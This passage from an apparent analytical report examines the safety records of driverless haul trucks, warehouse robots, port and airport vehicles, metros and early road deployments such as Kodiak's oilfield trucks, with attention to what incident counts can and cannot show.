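| Injury to a driver or technician | 136 (233) | 3 (6) |
| Contact between a truck and another machine | 135 (231) | 33 (66) |
| Truck failed to give way to another truck | 74 (127) | 0 (0) |
| Truck slid, or left its lane | 20 (34) | 190 (381) |
| System detected a possible collision ahead | not a category | 135 (271) |

Three-quarters of the driverless incidents were lane departures or detections of a possible collision. Crewed trucks could drift out of their lanes without anyone filing a report, and they had no system to log possible collisions that they avoided. Counting these events alongside injuries makes the two kinds of truck look almost equally safe. The driverless trucks' rate of contact with other machines was about 71% lower, close to BHP's figure for collisions. The categories do not match exactly, but the 75% and 10% figures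 are compatible.

Injuries fell even more. Most of the drivers' injuries were to the back, neck and shoulders, from hours of sitting in a truck that jolts over rough roads and shakes when an excavator drops rock into it. Removing the driver prevents these injuries no matter how well the truck drives. The three people hurt by driverless trucks were technicians or refuelers, one of whom put a hand into a spinning laser scanner that looked stationary.

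Chance could also explain the 10% difference. If incidents happened independently, two equally safe fleets would show a difference at least this large about 8% of the time.

The study's rates are also inconsistent. Its overall rate for the mine, 921 incidents per million hours, is higher than the rate for any single year, which is impossible if both use the same hours. The annual rates imply more truck hours than the overall rate does. If the hours missing from the overall rate were mostly driverless ones from the last year, when the mine had finished converting its fleet, the driverless rate would be lower than 866 and the advantage larger than 10%. The counts of each kind of incident do not depend on the hours, so they are more reliable evidence than the rates.

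The way people filed reports also affected the count. When Pascoe first searched the database for health and safety incidents, he could not find some driverless truck incidents he already knew about. Staff had filed a significant share of them as financial losses, presumably because a damaged truck with nobody in it looked like a cost rather than a danger. Counting only events filed under safety would have made the same trucks look safer. Pascoe and colleagues also warn that workers may not have reported every incident.

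Incident rates depend heavily on which events are counted. Rio Tinto reported 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its crewed ones, a tenfold difference. The rate for crewed trucks at Jimblebar was 968, about 350 times Rio Tinto's crewed rate. Rio Tinto counted near misses that involved a possible collision, while the Jimblebar log included everything down to a damaged fuel hose. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that most of Rio Tinto's driverless sites are in Australia, so other differences between its mines may explain part of the tenfold gap.

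Together, these figures are good evidence that driverless haulage reduced collisions and injuries at these mines. However, they measure the combined effect of the trucks, the control system and the site protections.

### Fifty-three incidents in Western Australia

Reports to the regulator give more detail about what went wrong. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 summaries of incidents with driverless haul trucks in Western Australia between January 2010 and May 2021. The regulator published them to alert other mines, and they cover only events serious enough to report. Under the 2015 code, for example, a mine had to report a truck that failed to stop when told to, but not one that failed to start. The summaries show which problems recurred, but they don't include operating hours, so they can't be used to calculate incident rates or to tell whether crewed trucks would have done better.

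The most common problem, with 18 cases, was a crewed vehicle and a driverless truck getting in each other's way. Seven of these cases ended in a collision. Ten other incidents involved a loss of traction, usually on a wet road, and another ten followed faults in mechanical or electrical parts.

In several of the conflicts, the driver of the crewed vehicle had the right information on the screen but misread it or looked at it too late. One pickup driver could not find a truck's permission line and was zooming out on the map when he saw the truck's headlights turn toward him. The vehicles stopped 5 to 10 meters apart. Another driver was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats, out of his normal line of sight, and stopped about 4 meters from a truck. In 2016 a water cart driver saw an approaching truck on the screen and decided there was room for both vehicles. The truck braked when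 it detected the cart, but its wheels locked and the two collided.

In January 2018, a pickup driver failed to give way at an intersection and passed within 10 meters of a driverless truck that had braked to avoid a collision. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the driver probably saw the truck and trusted it to stop. They note that the same behavior could kill someone if the truck lost its grip on a wet road. The driver never reported the incident, and the mine learned of it from the truck's recorded data.

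The traction incidents also show that driverless trucks depend on people. In July 2017 a truck going downhill at 47 kilometers per hour slid on a road that someone had overwatered. It braked hard, left its lane and came to rest against an earth bank. Engineers concluded that it had operated as designed. In May 2018 another truck slid from wet ground onto dry, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its side. An experienced driver might have noticed the wet road and slowed down. At Jimblebar, drivers of crewed trucks used to warn each other about slippery sections. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say that nobody knows whether driverless trucks lose traction more often overall than crewed ones.

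In March 2019 two driverless trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine after heavy rain made one of them slide. According to Mining Technology, a state official said BHP had not limited the trucks' speed because the rain was unexpected. The regulator ordered the company to make improvements. No workers were nearby, so the site's separation of people from trucks worked despite the loss of control.

Stopping trucks when a radio link is lost can also create a danger when they start again. In December 2019, two workers went to recover two trucks that had stopped after a communications trailer failed, according to the state mining department's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (DMIRS, 2021). The trucks had stopped only because other vehicles nearby had lost their radio links, and the safety bubbles around those vehicles were blocking the way. Everyone believed that the trucks had lost their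 own links and could not move. When staff switched off the last of the nearby vehicles, its bubble disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off.

One worker had reached the cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past. DMIRS listed several causes, including that the workers had not checked the trucks' status lights and that the trucks had not detected a person about to board. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that every part of the system had worked as designed.

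After a communications failure at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, an excavator operator lowered the bucket and got out of the cab. The link came back while the operator was returning, and a driverless truck that was already in position reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. Queensland's chief coal mine inspector told Australia's Mining Monthly that none of the equipment was defective.

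### The water-cart collision of 2014

The best-documented collision between a driverless truck and a crewed vehicle happened at Jimblebar on a night shift in August 2014. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and drive around a loop to get into position under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and loop existed in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or marked out the intersection on the ground, or told the other drivers what the loop was for.

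A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen that showed the driverless truck's assigned path but was not fully aware of where the truck would go. When the truck turned across the road, the driver tried to steer clear. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 kilometers per hour it could not stop in time. The collision badly damaged the truck and left the water cart driver with minor injuries.

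WorkSafe Western Australia traced the accident partly to poor procedures for planning roads and adding them to the control system. The truck followed the digital road exactly as instructed, where a human driver might have hesitated on seeing no intersection. No markings on the road warned the water cart driver of the turn, so the driver had to rely on the screen.

Mine operators learned from it. The 2015 code lists failure to mark a virtual intersection on the ground as a risk that companies should plan for. According to Pascoe and colleagues, Western Australian mines also adopted a system that predicts where crewed vehicles are heading, so that driverless trucks can slow down earlier. Both improvements are useful, but they depend on the operator's control over the site. The company can mark its own intersections, and it can predict a water cart's path because the cart carries the company's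 equipment.

### Whether anyone has died

Mining companies and their suppliers often report zero injuries, or zero of a certain kind, with driverless trucks. Komatsu's *AHS and Safety* reports no injuries related to autonomous haul trucks since 2008. If that covers every maker's trucks, the water cart driver's injuries in 2014 and the three injuries in the Jimblebar log contradict it. It may be true of Komatsu's own trucks, or under a narrower definition of "related". *When Robots Collide* (2025), from the trade website OpenAutonomy, relays Caterpillar's more precise claim of no lost-time injuries in 90 million miles with more than 550 trucks. A lost-time injury keeps a worker off the job, so minor injuries would not count.

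Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe no incident in which a driverless haul truck killed someone. But they found no detailed records outside Australia, and most of the trucks are now in China. Nobody has published the evidence needed to show that driverless haul trucks have never killed anyone worldwide.

Each accident needs checking to establish whether the truck was driverless. On July 24, 2026, a haul truck and a pickup collided at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland, killing the pickup's passenger. Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026) described a large truck reversing over the smaller vehicle, much as the driverless truck at Goonyella had reversed into an excavator. But the Peak Downs truck had a driver, who was uninjured, according to Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026).

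On July 6, a miner at Morenci, Arizona, died when the haul truck he was operating hit another haul truck. The US Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Fatality Alert* (2026) does not specify whether the other truck had a driver.

Even a confirmed record of zero deaths would be weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because deaths involving crewed haul trucks are also rare. All of Western Australia had five fatal incidents involving them between 2000 and 2012. Even if haul roads were just like streets, zero deaths in Caterpillar's 90 million miles would, by the 3/n rule, exclude only death rates above about 3.3 per 100 million miles, three times the rate on American roads in 2013.

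### Where people meet the system

In the Jimblebar log, crewed trucks failed to give way to each other 74 times. Driverless trucks never did, because the control system gave each stretch of road to one truck at a time. But incidents in which clean-up machines, such as the bulldozers that clear spilled rock around an excavator, were the main hazard rose from 3 with crewed trucks to 66 with driverless ones. The control system could move a truck's lane from one side of the excavator to the other, and bulldozer operators who were not watching their screens found trucks driving into their work area.

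Slippery roads caused even more incidents at Jimblebar (116). But among the more serious cases that reached the regulator, conflicts with crewed vehicles were the largest group. They happened even though the people in those vehicles had training, radios, screens and an employer who could discipline them for breaking the rules.

Separation is much stricter in many underground mines, where loaders drive themselves between the rock face and the dumping point in areas closed to other vehicles and to people on foot. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from these loaders and think the isolation is part of the reason.

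Some newer surface mines are now running crewed and driverless trucks on the same roads. Their records will include more encounters with human drivers, so those records will be more relevant to public roads than records from separated fleets. But at one such mine, the control system treats crewed trucks as if they were driverless. A truck that leaves the mine for a public road will encounter people far more often, and most of them will have no training, no screen and no radio to send their position to the truck.

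## Safety records from ports, warehouses, airports and metros

Warehouses, container ports, airports and metros also keep people apart from machines, to varying degrees. Their published safety records are thinner than those of the Australian mines, and much of the information comes from the companies that run the machines. The best evidence comes from Amazon's warehouses, where researchers studied injuries to people working alongside robots.

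### Warehouses

Amazon uses more than a million robots, most of which carry shelves of goods to workers, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), which cites BBC News. In conventional fulfillment centers, workers walk the aisles to collect items for online orders, whereas in robotic ones they stand at stations and robots bring them the shelves. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) describes physical barriers as the classical way to protect workers from such robots. Some newer systems instead surround each robot with a moving safety zone, so that people and robots can share the floor.

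Robots seldom cause severe injuries directly. Humanoid Liability's *Warehouse Robot Injuries*, a legal information page, counts 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, between 2015 and 2022. Mobile robots were involved in 23 of them. But employers file these reports only for the worst injuries, such as amputations, and the count does not account for how many hours people worked near robots.

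In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran studied yearly records from 141 Amazon fulfillment centers between 2016 and 2020, counting all recorded injuries, whether or not a robot touched anyone. Robotic centers had 40% fewer severe injuries (those that made someone miss work) but 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries include broken bones and bad falls, while non-severe ones include sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025).

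The robots had taken over much of the heavy lifting and walking, and the remaining workers did a narrower range of tasks at a faster pace. The researchers analyzed thousands of online posts, in which some workers at robotic centers described the job as "not physically exhausting" but also reported targets two to three times higher than elsewhere. SupplyChainBrain, citing an investigation by the news organization Reveal, puts the expected pace at about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones.

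If pace causes the extra injuries, the gap should widen when orders surge. Burtch and colleagues tested this by comparing sprains and strains with other injuries, such as cuts and fractures, at both kinds of center in busy and ordinary periods. Sprains and strains rose more at the robotic centers around Black Friday and Amazon's Prime Day sale. More careful recording of every injury at robotic centers all year would not produce this pattern.

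Whether robots raise a warehouse's total number of injuries depends on its mix of injury types before it adopts them. The hypothetical example below applies the study's percentages to a conventional warehouse with equal numbers of each type.

| Injuries for the same amount of work | Conventional center | Robotic center |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 60 |
| Non-severe | 100 | 177 |
| Total | 200 | 237 |

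The total rises whenever the conventional center has more than about 52 non-severe injuries for every 100 severe ones.

This helps explain why a union coalition's analysis, quoted in OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*, seems to contradict the study. It found that Amazon's robotic facilities had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, over 54% more than its other facilities. The coalition, like the US Senate's committee on health and labor (HELP), counted injuries as serious if they led to lighter duties or missed work, so its figure includes many that Burtch and colleagues called non-severe. The wider definition probably does not explain the whole gap, because that would require conventional centers to have about four non-severe injuries for every severe one. The coalition compared average rates, so other differences between the buildings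 may also have contributed.

Managers can also affect the figures by giving an injured worker light tasks instead of time off, so that a severe injury is recorded as non-severe. The Nation (2024) reported that 5.1 of every 100 Amazon warehouse workers had an injury that led to a job transfer, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the industry. Amazon replied that the categories are "subjective" and that its competitors report under different codes. If robotic centers reassigned injured workers more often than other centers did, that could explain part of both the 40% fall in severe injuries and the 77% rise in non-severe ones. It is a less plausible explanation for the extra strains at busy times.

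Amazon's own research also connects pace with injury. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024) reported that in a study called Project Elderwand, Amazon found that the more items workers picked from robotic storage units in a shift, the more likely they were to hurt their backs. According to the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), the project identified an upper limit for safe picking that workers regularly exceeded and Amazon declined to impose. Amazon called the project's proposed solutions ineffective and said it had made other ergonomic improvements. The committee's majority staff wrote the report and relied heavily on workers' accounts because Amazon supplied only 285 documents.

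In 2015 OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warned Amazon about repeated bending and long shifts at a robotic warehouse in New Jersey, according to Carrier Management (2020). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has since called on OSHA to get better at identifying such hazards in warehouses.

Newer figures do not show whether the pattern continues, because they combine robotic and conventional sites. Amazon reports that over six years its worldwide rate of recordable injuries (those needing more than first aid) fell by 43% and its rate of lost-time injuries by 70%. *Failure To Deliver* (2025), from the same union coalition, the Strategic Organizing Center, found that 38% of Amazon's US workers were in facilities where the recordable rate rose between 2023 and 2024. Amazon's figures also show that lost-time injuries have become a smaller share of recordable injuries, so a safety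 claim based on lost time alone would leave out a larger share of injuries than before.

### Ports

At an automated container terminal like ECT's in Rotterdam, guided vehicles carry containers between the ship cranes and the storage stacks, in a zone closed to people on foot. Automatic cranes work the stacks, and road trucks collect containers on the landward side. S&P Global says a similar separation at Norfolk, Virginia, makes the semi-automated stacking cranes less likely to hit truck drivers or dockworkers.

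Good injury data for these sites are hard to find. GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024) found that all ten of the largest US container ports use some automation, though many use it to track containers rather than move them. Some people GAO interviewed said automation can make workers safer, but GAO did not measure injury rates.

The UCLA Labor Center (2023) was more skeptical. It found no clear evidence that automated ports are safer, either in the research literature or in the experience of terminal operators and labor representatives. Its interviewees broadly agreed that automation could create immediate risks for workers. Both reports rely heavily on people with jobs or investments at stake, so they show that the industry disagrees about safety without establishing which side is right.

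Long-term injury trends are also a poor guide to automation's effect on safety. Sisson's *Automation and Safety in Container Terminals* cites industry statistics showing that dockworkers on the US West Coast suffered three to four injuries per full-time worker every year before 1960. The rate fell sharply when companies began packing goods into containers instead of having dockworkers handle loose cargo piece by piece, which happened before any port had driverless vehicles. A terminal operator that compared its present injury rate with the rate in 1960 would credit automation with gains that came from containers.

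A useful study would compare injuries per hour worked at automated and crewed container terminals with similar traffic. It would need to include the technicians who enter the closed zone to repair stopped vehicles, since they are most exposed to the machines.

### Airports

An airport apron, where aircraft park and load, is busier than a port's closed zone and has a wider mix of traffic, including baggage tractors, buses, fuel trucks, aircraft and people on foot. But the airport decides who may enter. An official at Hong Kong's airport told Bloomberg in 2022 that the apron was the best place to start with autonomous vehicles because most of it is controlled and the airport tracks every vehicle and aircraft there (The Star, *Hong Kong airport’s Robobus offers glimpse of driverless future*, 2022). The airport still kept a driver in the seat when it demonstrated an autonomous bus, which made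 an emergency stop when the reporter walked in front of it.

Hong Kong's airport now has more than 70 driverless vehicles, including at least 56 baggage and cargo tractors, eight patrol cars and six staff buses. They have driven more than 3 million kilometers (about 1.9 million miles), according to operator figures in International Airport Review's *Hong Kong Airport leads world with autonomous vehicle fleet*. At the American injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about a 24% chance of covering this distance without a reported injury. Even a record with no injuries would therefore not show that the vehicles are safer than human drivers on ordinary roads.

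The system had two collisions in the summer of 2025. In one, on June 22, two driverless staff buses hit each other at a T-junction in the restricted area. No passengers were aboard and nobody was hurt. The Standard reported that one bus had failed to give way. The airport suspended all its driverless buses. RTHK's *Autonomous bus runs partially resume after collision* (2025) reported that the two buses had been traveling at less than 5 kilometers per hour. The Standard's *Airport to adjust autonomous bus algorithms after collision* quoted an airport director as saying that the brakes had worked and the buses had come almost to a stop 0.3 seconds apart, but that the software for handling junctions needed improvement.

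A restricted area does not by itself prevent driverless vehicles from failing to give way to each other. The trucks at Jimblebar never made this mistake, but the buses in Hong Kong collided even though one operator controlled the road and both buses.

In August a driverless bus detected an obstruction and stopped. A duty officer mistakenly told it to continue, and it hit the back of a parked aircraft tow tractor that was sticking out into the lane, Mok reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The bus had no passengers and nobody was hurt. The bus's detection had worked, and human supervision, which was one of the site's protections, caused the collision.

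Neither collision involved an aircraft or a person on foot. Both involved buses, which make up only six of the 70 or so vehicles. Dividing two collisions by the fleet's 3 million kilometers would make the buses look much safer than they are, because most of the fleet is tractors. To judge the buses properly, an outsider would need the distance driven by each type of vehicle and a list of minor collisions and emergency stops. Eight months before the first collision, the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Operationalization of Autonomous Vehicles at the Hong Kong International Airport* (2024) described the department's approval process as rigorous and evidence-based.

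Other airports are at an earlier stage:

- Singapore's Changi Airport put two baggage tractors into live service between Terminals 1 and 4 in January 2026, with no driver aboard, after nearly a year of trials and more than 5,000 test trips, according to Pack (2026), in *Changi Airport deploys autonomous tractors in airside baggage operations*. A remote operator watches them from a control center, as Future Travel Experience's *Changi Airport deploys autonomous tractors in major step towards airside automation* (2026) explains.
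- At Kansai in Japan, a baggage tractor has run around Terminal 2 with nobody aboard, in a trial described in Ground Handling International's *EZTow starts driverless trials at Kansai International Airport*. Its tasks included detecting and responding to pedestrians.
- Tokyo's Haneda tested a tractor with no driver in the cab in 2024. It towed up to six cargo containers along a route of about two kilometers, according to AFP's *Tokyo airport trials driverless cargo vehicle* (2024).

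The reports on these three airports come mostly from the airports and their suppliers, and they include no incident rates. Even if all 5,000 of Changi's test trips had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,700 trips, by the 3/n rule.

Hong Kong's airport also plans to carry passengers on public roads. The city's Transport Department has approved trials on the airport island without a backup operator in the vehicle, after successful remote tests, according to AutoTechInsight's *Hong Kong Transport Department approves fully driverless autonomous vehicle trials*.

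### Metros

Metros have the longest record of any driverless transport. Kobe in Japan opened a driverless urban line in 1981, and Lille in France opened a driverless metro in 1983. Railway engineers classify trains that run with no staff aboard as grade of automation 4, or GoA4. Grade 3 trains have no driver but carry an attendant. London's Docklands Light Railway has run this way since 1987, according to Wikipedia's *List of driverless train systems*.

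Automating a metro train is much easier than automating a car. Rails steer the train, and fences, tunnels and viaducts keep people and cars off the line. The signaling system tracks every train and keeps it out of any section of line that another train occupies, much as a mine's control system does with trucks. At stations, the train itself does not have to recognize a person. Many driverless metros have glass doors along the platform edge that open only when a train has stopped behind them. Vancouver's trains have run without such doors since the 1980s, but sensors on the track at stations stop the trains if someone falls.

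Most main lines lack these protections. Roads cross them, many stations have open platforms, and trees, animals and trespassers can get onto the track. A fast train may need more than a kilometer to stop, so its sensors would have to detect obstacles from much farther away than a car's do. Freight and passenger trains from several companies share the line, and the automatic driving equipment has to work with signals and trains from different makers. Engineers regard this integration as one of the main barriers to driverless trains outside metros. When a signal or a train fails in the countryside, the driver may be the only railway employee nearby.

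In 2025 a Czech railway equipment maker began commercial service on its own test line, between Dolní Bousov and Kopidlno, using trains that can run without a driver. According to the Wikipedia list, the service operated at grade 3 automation, with staff aboard, and only on some weekends in the tourist season. By then, Lille's driverless metro had been running for more than 40 years.

Driverless trains have spread mainly to places with the same protections. At the end of 2018, 42 cities had 64 fully automated metro lines covering 1,026 kilometers, according to the *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) from UITP, the international public transport association. UITP expected the length to triple by 2023, but it reached only 1,686 kilometers, or 9% of the world's metro routes, Rollingstock World reported in *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030*. The French operator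 RATP Dev now puts the total at more than 2,300 kilometers, according to Railway Pro's *Study*.

Most metros still have staff on their trains, even though their tracks are already fenced off. Converting an old line means replacing its signals and often its trains while passengers keep using it, and unions may resist. Main lines also faced obstacles other than a lack of safety evidence, so their slow progress does not prove that driverless trains would be dangerous there. It does show that four decades of successful metro operation did not give railways a way to run driverless trains safely without fences, platform doors and signals. Metro operators could take the technology to a new city only by building those protections there too.

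These counts of lines and kilometers measure how widely operators use the technology, but not injuries per passenger or per train-kilometer. Measuring how much removing the driver improves safety would require comparing driverless lines with crewed lines that also have platform doors, because the doors prevent falls whether or not the train has a driver.

### Where the harm goes

At all four kinds of site, the operator has removed much of the need for machines to interpret human behavior. The remaining danger falls mainly on workers who still have to work with the machines, such as order pickers, repair technicians and remote supervisors. Collision counts may not include the harm to these workers.

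Removing people from a task also has different effects at different sites. At the Jimblebar mine, injuries fell because drivers no longer sat in jolting trucks. Amazon's pickers no longer had to walk the aisles, but they stayed in the building and had to keep up with the machines. This probably explains much of why injuries fell sharply at the mine while the warehouses had mixed results. A company using either record as evidence about a new setting would have to work out who will still be near the machine there and what their jobs will be like.

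Harm can also shift to people outside the company. A driverless truck on a public road has no driver to injure, but it can still hit a cyclist. If the company counted driver and cyclist injuries together, the total might fall even as cyclists were hurt more often.

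## Vehicles that moved from private sites to public streets

Few driverless vehicles have been developed on private land and then moved to public roads, although their makers often describe this progression. Some of the best-known examples started on public roads. There are therefore few records for judging how well safety on a private site predicts safety on a street.

### Kodiak's trucks in the oilfield

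Kodiak, a California company that makes self-driving systems for heavy trucks, comes closest to the usual progression from private sites to public roads. Since December 2024, its customer Atlas Energy Solutions has used the system to haul sand to oil wells on private roads in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, with nobody in the cab. Kodiak now plans to carry freight between Dallas and Houston, also with nobody in the cab. The trade magazine FleetOwner reported that Kodiak's leaders described the oilfield service as the first stage of a plan that leads to long-haul trucking.

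But Kodiak AI started on the highway. In an early article, *Introducing the Kodiak Driver*, the company said it expected its system to drive only on highways for the foreseeable future, with human drivers handling both ends of each trip. It has hauled freight on public roads with safety drivers since 2019, according to its annual report for 2025. Founder Don Burnette told FleetOwner that the company used its highway trucks for the first driverless run in the oilfield.

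Kodiak's first driverless oilfield run, in May 2024, covered 21 miles in two hours and seven minutes. The truck averaged 10 miles per hour and never exceeded 15, according to CCJ's *Kodiak Robotics makes first driverless haul on Texas oilfield*. According to Tank Transport's *Kodiak Driverless Trucks Revolutionize Permian Oilfield Logistics* (2025), a largely promotional account, software confines the trucks to approved private routes, where they rarely meet the public. If heavy equipment blocks the way, a remote operator can give the truck new instructions or steer it at low speed.

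The oilfield was harder to drive in than the highway in some respects, because its roads have no lane lines and their surface changes after rain or heavy use. Kodiak had to refine the part of its software that decides how to cross potholes, puddles and ditches, as Bigelow explains in *America needs autonomous trucks. Here's why* on the company's website.

Kodiak therefore has two safety records, and neither covers a truck driving itself at highway speed with nobody aboard.

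| | Oilfield roads | Dallas–Houston route |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the cab | None | Safety driver or observer |
| Speed | Usually under 20 mph | Highway speeds |
| Experience | About 58,000 paid hours by the end of September 2026 | More than 3.5 million autonomous miles since 2019 |
| Other road users | Mostly oilfield workers | Anyone |

The oilfield hours come from 中财网's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, and the highway miles come from Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Both figures originally came from Kodiak.

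The oilfield safety record covers relatively few miles. Even if the trucks had averaged 20 miles per hour for all 58,000 hours, they would have covered less than 1.2 million miles. At the American injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about a 41% chance of driving that far without a reported injury. Tank Transport reported no serious incidents up to late 2025, when the fleet had worked far fewer than 58,000 hours.

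The highway record is much longer and comes from the relevant road, but a safety driver or observer was always aboard. By September 2026, Kodiak reported that its trucks were completing the Houston run, including the surface streets at each end, without the observer taking control. Those trips can't show how the software would handle a rare emergency alone.

Kodiak uses one AI architecture everywhere but writes a separate safety case for each environment, as Kodiak AI (2026) explained in September. The highway case builds on the oilfield one. Kodiak tracks progress by the share of claims and evidence that are "materially complete". Trucking Dive reported that this share was about 78% for the highway case in late 2025, a year after the oilfield service began. It rose to 84% by February 2026, 93% by August and 99% by early November.

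A 99% score does not mean that the truck is 99% safe, and more than 1% of the work may remain, since the last items may be the hardest. *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wallace, 2026) lists checking the primary and backup controls and validating the simulations among the remaining work. Still, the score's slow rise shows that the oilfield case left much unresolved. Kodiak warned investors in its annual report that extending the case to highways might take longer than expected, and that its ability to run driverless trucks at scale in varied conditions was "still largely unproven".

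On December 1, 2026, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described Kodiak as approaching its driverless highway debut. The company plans to start with five trucks carrying goods for IKEA on a 219-mile stretch of Interstate 45. If each truck drives that stretch once a day, the fleet will need about ten years to cover the 4 million injury-free miles that would show it causes no more injuries than ordinary drivers. Two hundred trucks could cover that distance in three months, but with the wider public exposure that concerned Strigini.

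### Aurora and Volvo

Aurora, a rival of Kodiak, began running trucks without a driver on the same Dallas–Houston corridor in spring 2025. It had developed its system mainly on public roads with safety drivers and had not first run a driverless oilfield fleet. A few weeks later it put an observer back in the cab at the request of the truck maker PACCAR, though it maintained that the system did not need one.

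Kodiak, with nearly two years of driverless oilfield work, was still preparing for its own highway launch in December 2026. This comparison shows that a company can reach driverless highway operation without first running a commercial fleet on a private site. It doesn't show that Kodiak's oilfield stage was useless, because the two companies differ in money, staff and launch standards, and the stage brought in revenue regardless of what it taught the engineers.

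Aurora has since moved toward the oilfield. It agreed to haul sand in the Permian Basin for Detmar Logistics on a route that combines high-speed interstate driving with local and private roads, according to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine. The trucks were to begin with a human supervisor aboard. Kodiak also hauls sand in the region, but Aurora's trucks have to handle interstate traffic.

Volvo Autonomous Solutions, part of the Swedish truck maker Volvo Group, has worked on both private sites and public roads. At a limestone mine in Brønnøy, Norway, its trucks carry rock about five kilometers to a crusher, partly through tunnels, on a route the mine controls. For American highways, Volvo builds trucks with backup steering and braking and installs Aurora's driving system. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas.

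In Texas, Volvo could reuse its knowledge of trucks, customers and remote operations. But it had developed its own driving software for the Brønnøy quarry, and on the highway it relied on Aurora's software, which had been developed on highways. A clean record at Brønnøy is therefore evidence about Volvo as an operator, but it provides almost no evidence about how Aurora's software will respond when a car cuts in.

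### Shuttles on campuses and in retirement communities

In the late 2010s, two French companies, EasyMile and Navya, sold small electric shuttles to universities, business parks and cities. Most ran on short fixed routes at about the speed of a bicycle, with an attendant aboard. The same models then moved onto public streets without a complete redesign, usually on equally short routes.

Sudden stops can endanger shuttle passengers even at low speed. In February 2020, an EasyMile shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, stopped abruptly from about 7 miles per hour, and a passenger fell from her seat. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, suspended passenger service on EasyMile's shuttles in ten states. EasyMile later resumed service with added precautions, such as seat belts.

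Rotterdam's container vehicles could brake suddenly for seagulls without hurting anyone, but the same braking in a shuttle can injure a passenger who is elderly, standing or not wearing a seat belt. Engineers who counted only collisions would have missed this risk, and the attendant could not prevent a stop that took less than a second.

Navya's best-known crash happened in November 2017, on the first day of a public service in Las Vegas, when a delivery truck slowly reversed into one of its shuttles. The shuttle had detected the truck and stopped, but it did not back away. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash mainly to the truck driver, who expected the shuttle to stop farther away. It also found that the attendant could not quickly reach the manual controller, which was in a storage compartment.

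Stopping is usually a sensible response on a site where other drivers know what the machine will do. On a street, a driver may expect the other vehicle to sound its horn, leave room or reverse. The shuttle stopped, as it was designed to, but many human drivers would have tried one of these other actions.

The American company Voyage chose retirement communities for its self-driving taxis, first in San Jose, California, and then at The Villages in Florida. Residents drove slowly and many needed transport, so the choice made sense for both safety and business. However, these communities were more like calm open settings than enclosed sites, because Voyage could choose its streets but could not control the cars, golf carts and pedestrians on them.

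Nobody found out whether Voyage's system could have worked in busier cities. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, bought Voyage in 2021 and absorbed its team. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. Navya entered receivership in 2023, and new owners took over its business. EasyMile put more effort into vehicles for industrial sites and airports, including the baggage tractor tested at Kansai.

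These outcomes are better evidence about the market than about crash risk, and they don't prove that the firms' vehicles were dangerous. A slow shuttle with an attendant costs about as much in wages as a bus with a driver, and carries fewer people. Removing the attendant would have improved the finances, but also removed the person who dealt with blocked lanes, confused passengers and unexpected stops. The firms' years of low-speed service don't prove that the vehicles were ready to run without that person.

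### Rotterdam's ParkShuttle

The ParkShuttle, which started in 1999, connects a metro station on the edge of Rotterdam with the Rivium business park. Its small driverless buses followed a dedicated lane and used magnets in the road surface to check their position. Barriers and signals protected the lane's crossings with other traffic. This gave the buses many of the protections of a metro at much lower cost.

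For the third generation, the operator and the Dutch manufacturer 2getthere planned to extend the route to a ferry stop, using public roads that the shuttles would share with cars and cyclists. The business park, the passengers and much of the operating experience stayed the same, but the extension required new vehicles with sensors and software for mixed traffic, and approval for the new section.

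Over two decades on a protected lane, the operator learned that people would ride in a bus without a driver, and gained practice with doors, batteries and breakdowns. The old vehicles did not need to recognize a cyclist who was about to turn, so their record on the lane could not show whether they would. To extend the service beyond the lane, the operator had to replace much of the vehicle that had earned that record.

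### Delivery robots

Starship, a company with Estonian roots, makes six-wheeled robots that carry groceries and meals at walking pace. It tested them on public sidewalks in Europe for several years before its first large campus service began, at George Mason University in Virginia, in January 2019. The robots can be mistaken for another system that matured in a sheltered place because customers often see them on university campuses.

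Campuses suited the robot delivery business because thousands of customers lived close together and one institution could give permission for the whole area. But campuses were not enclosed. In October 2019 a wheelchair user at the University of Pittsburgh reported that a Starship robot had blocked the ramp she needed to get off a busy street as the lights changed. The robot did not hit her.

Similar conflicts appeared on a larger scale when companies such as Serve Robotics and Coco expanded in American cities. In September 2025 a widely shared video showed a Serve robot and a man on a mobility scooter colliding on a sidewalk in West Hollywood, California. In January 2026 a passenger train in Miami destroyed a Coco robot that had stopped on the tracks.

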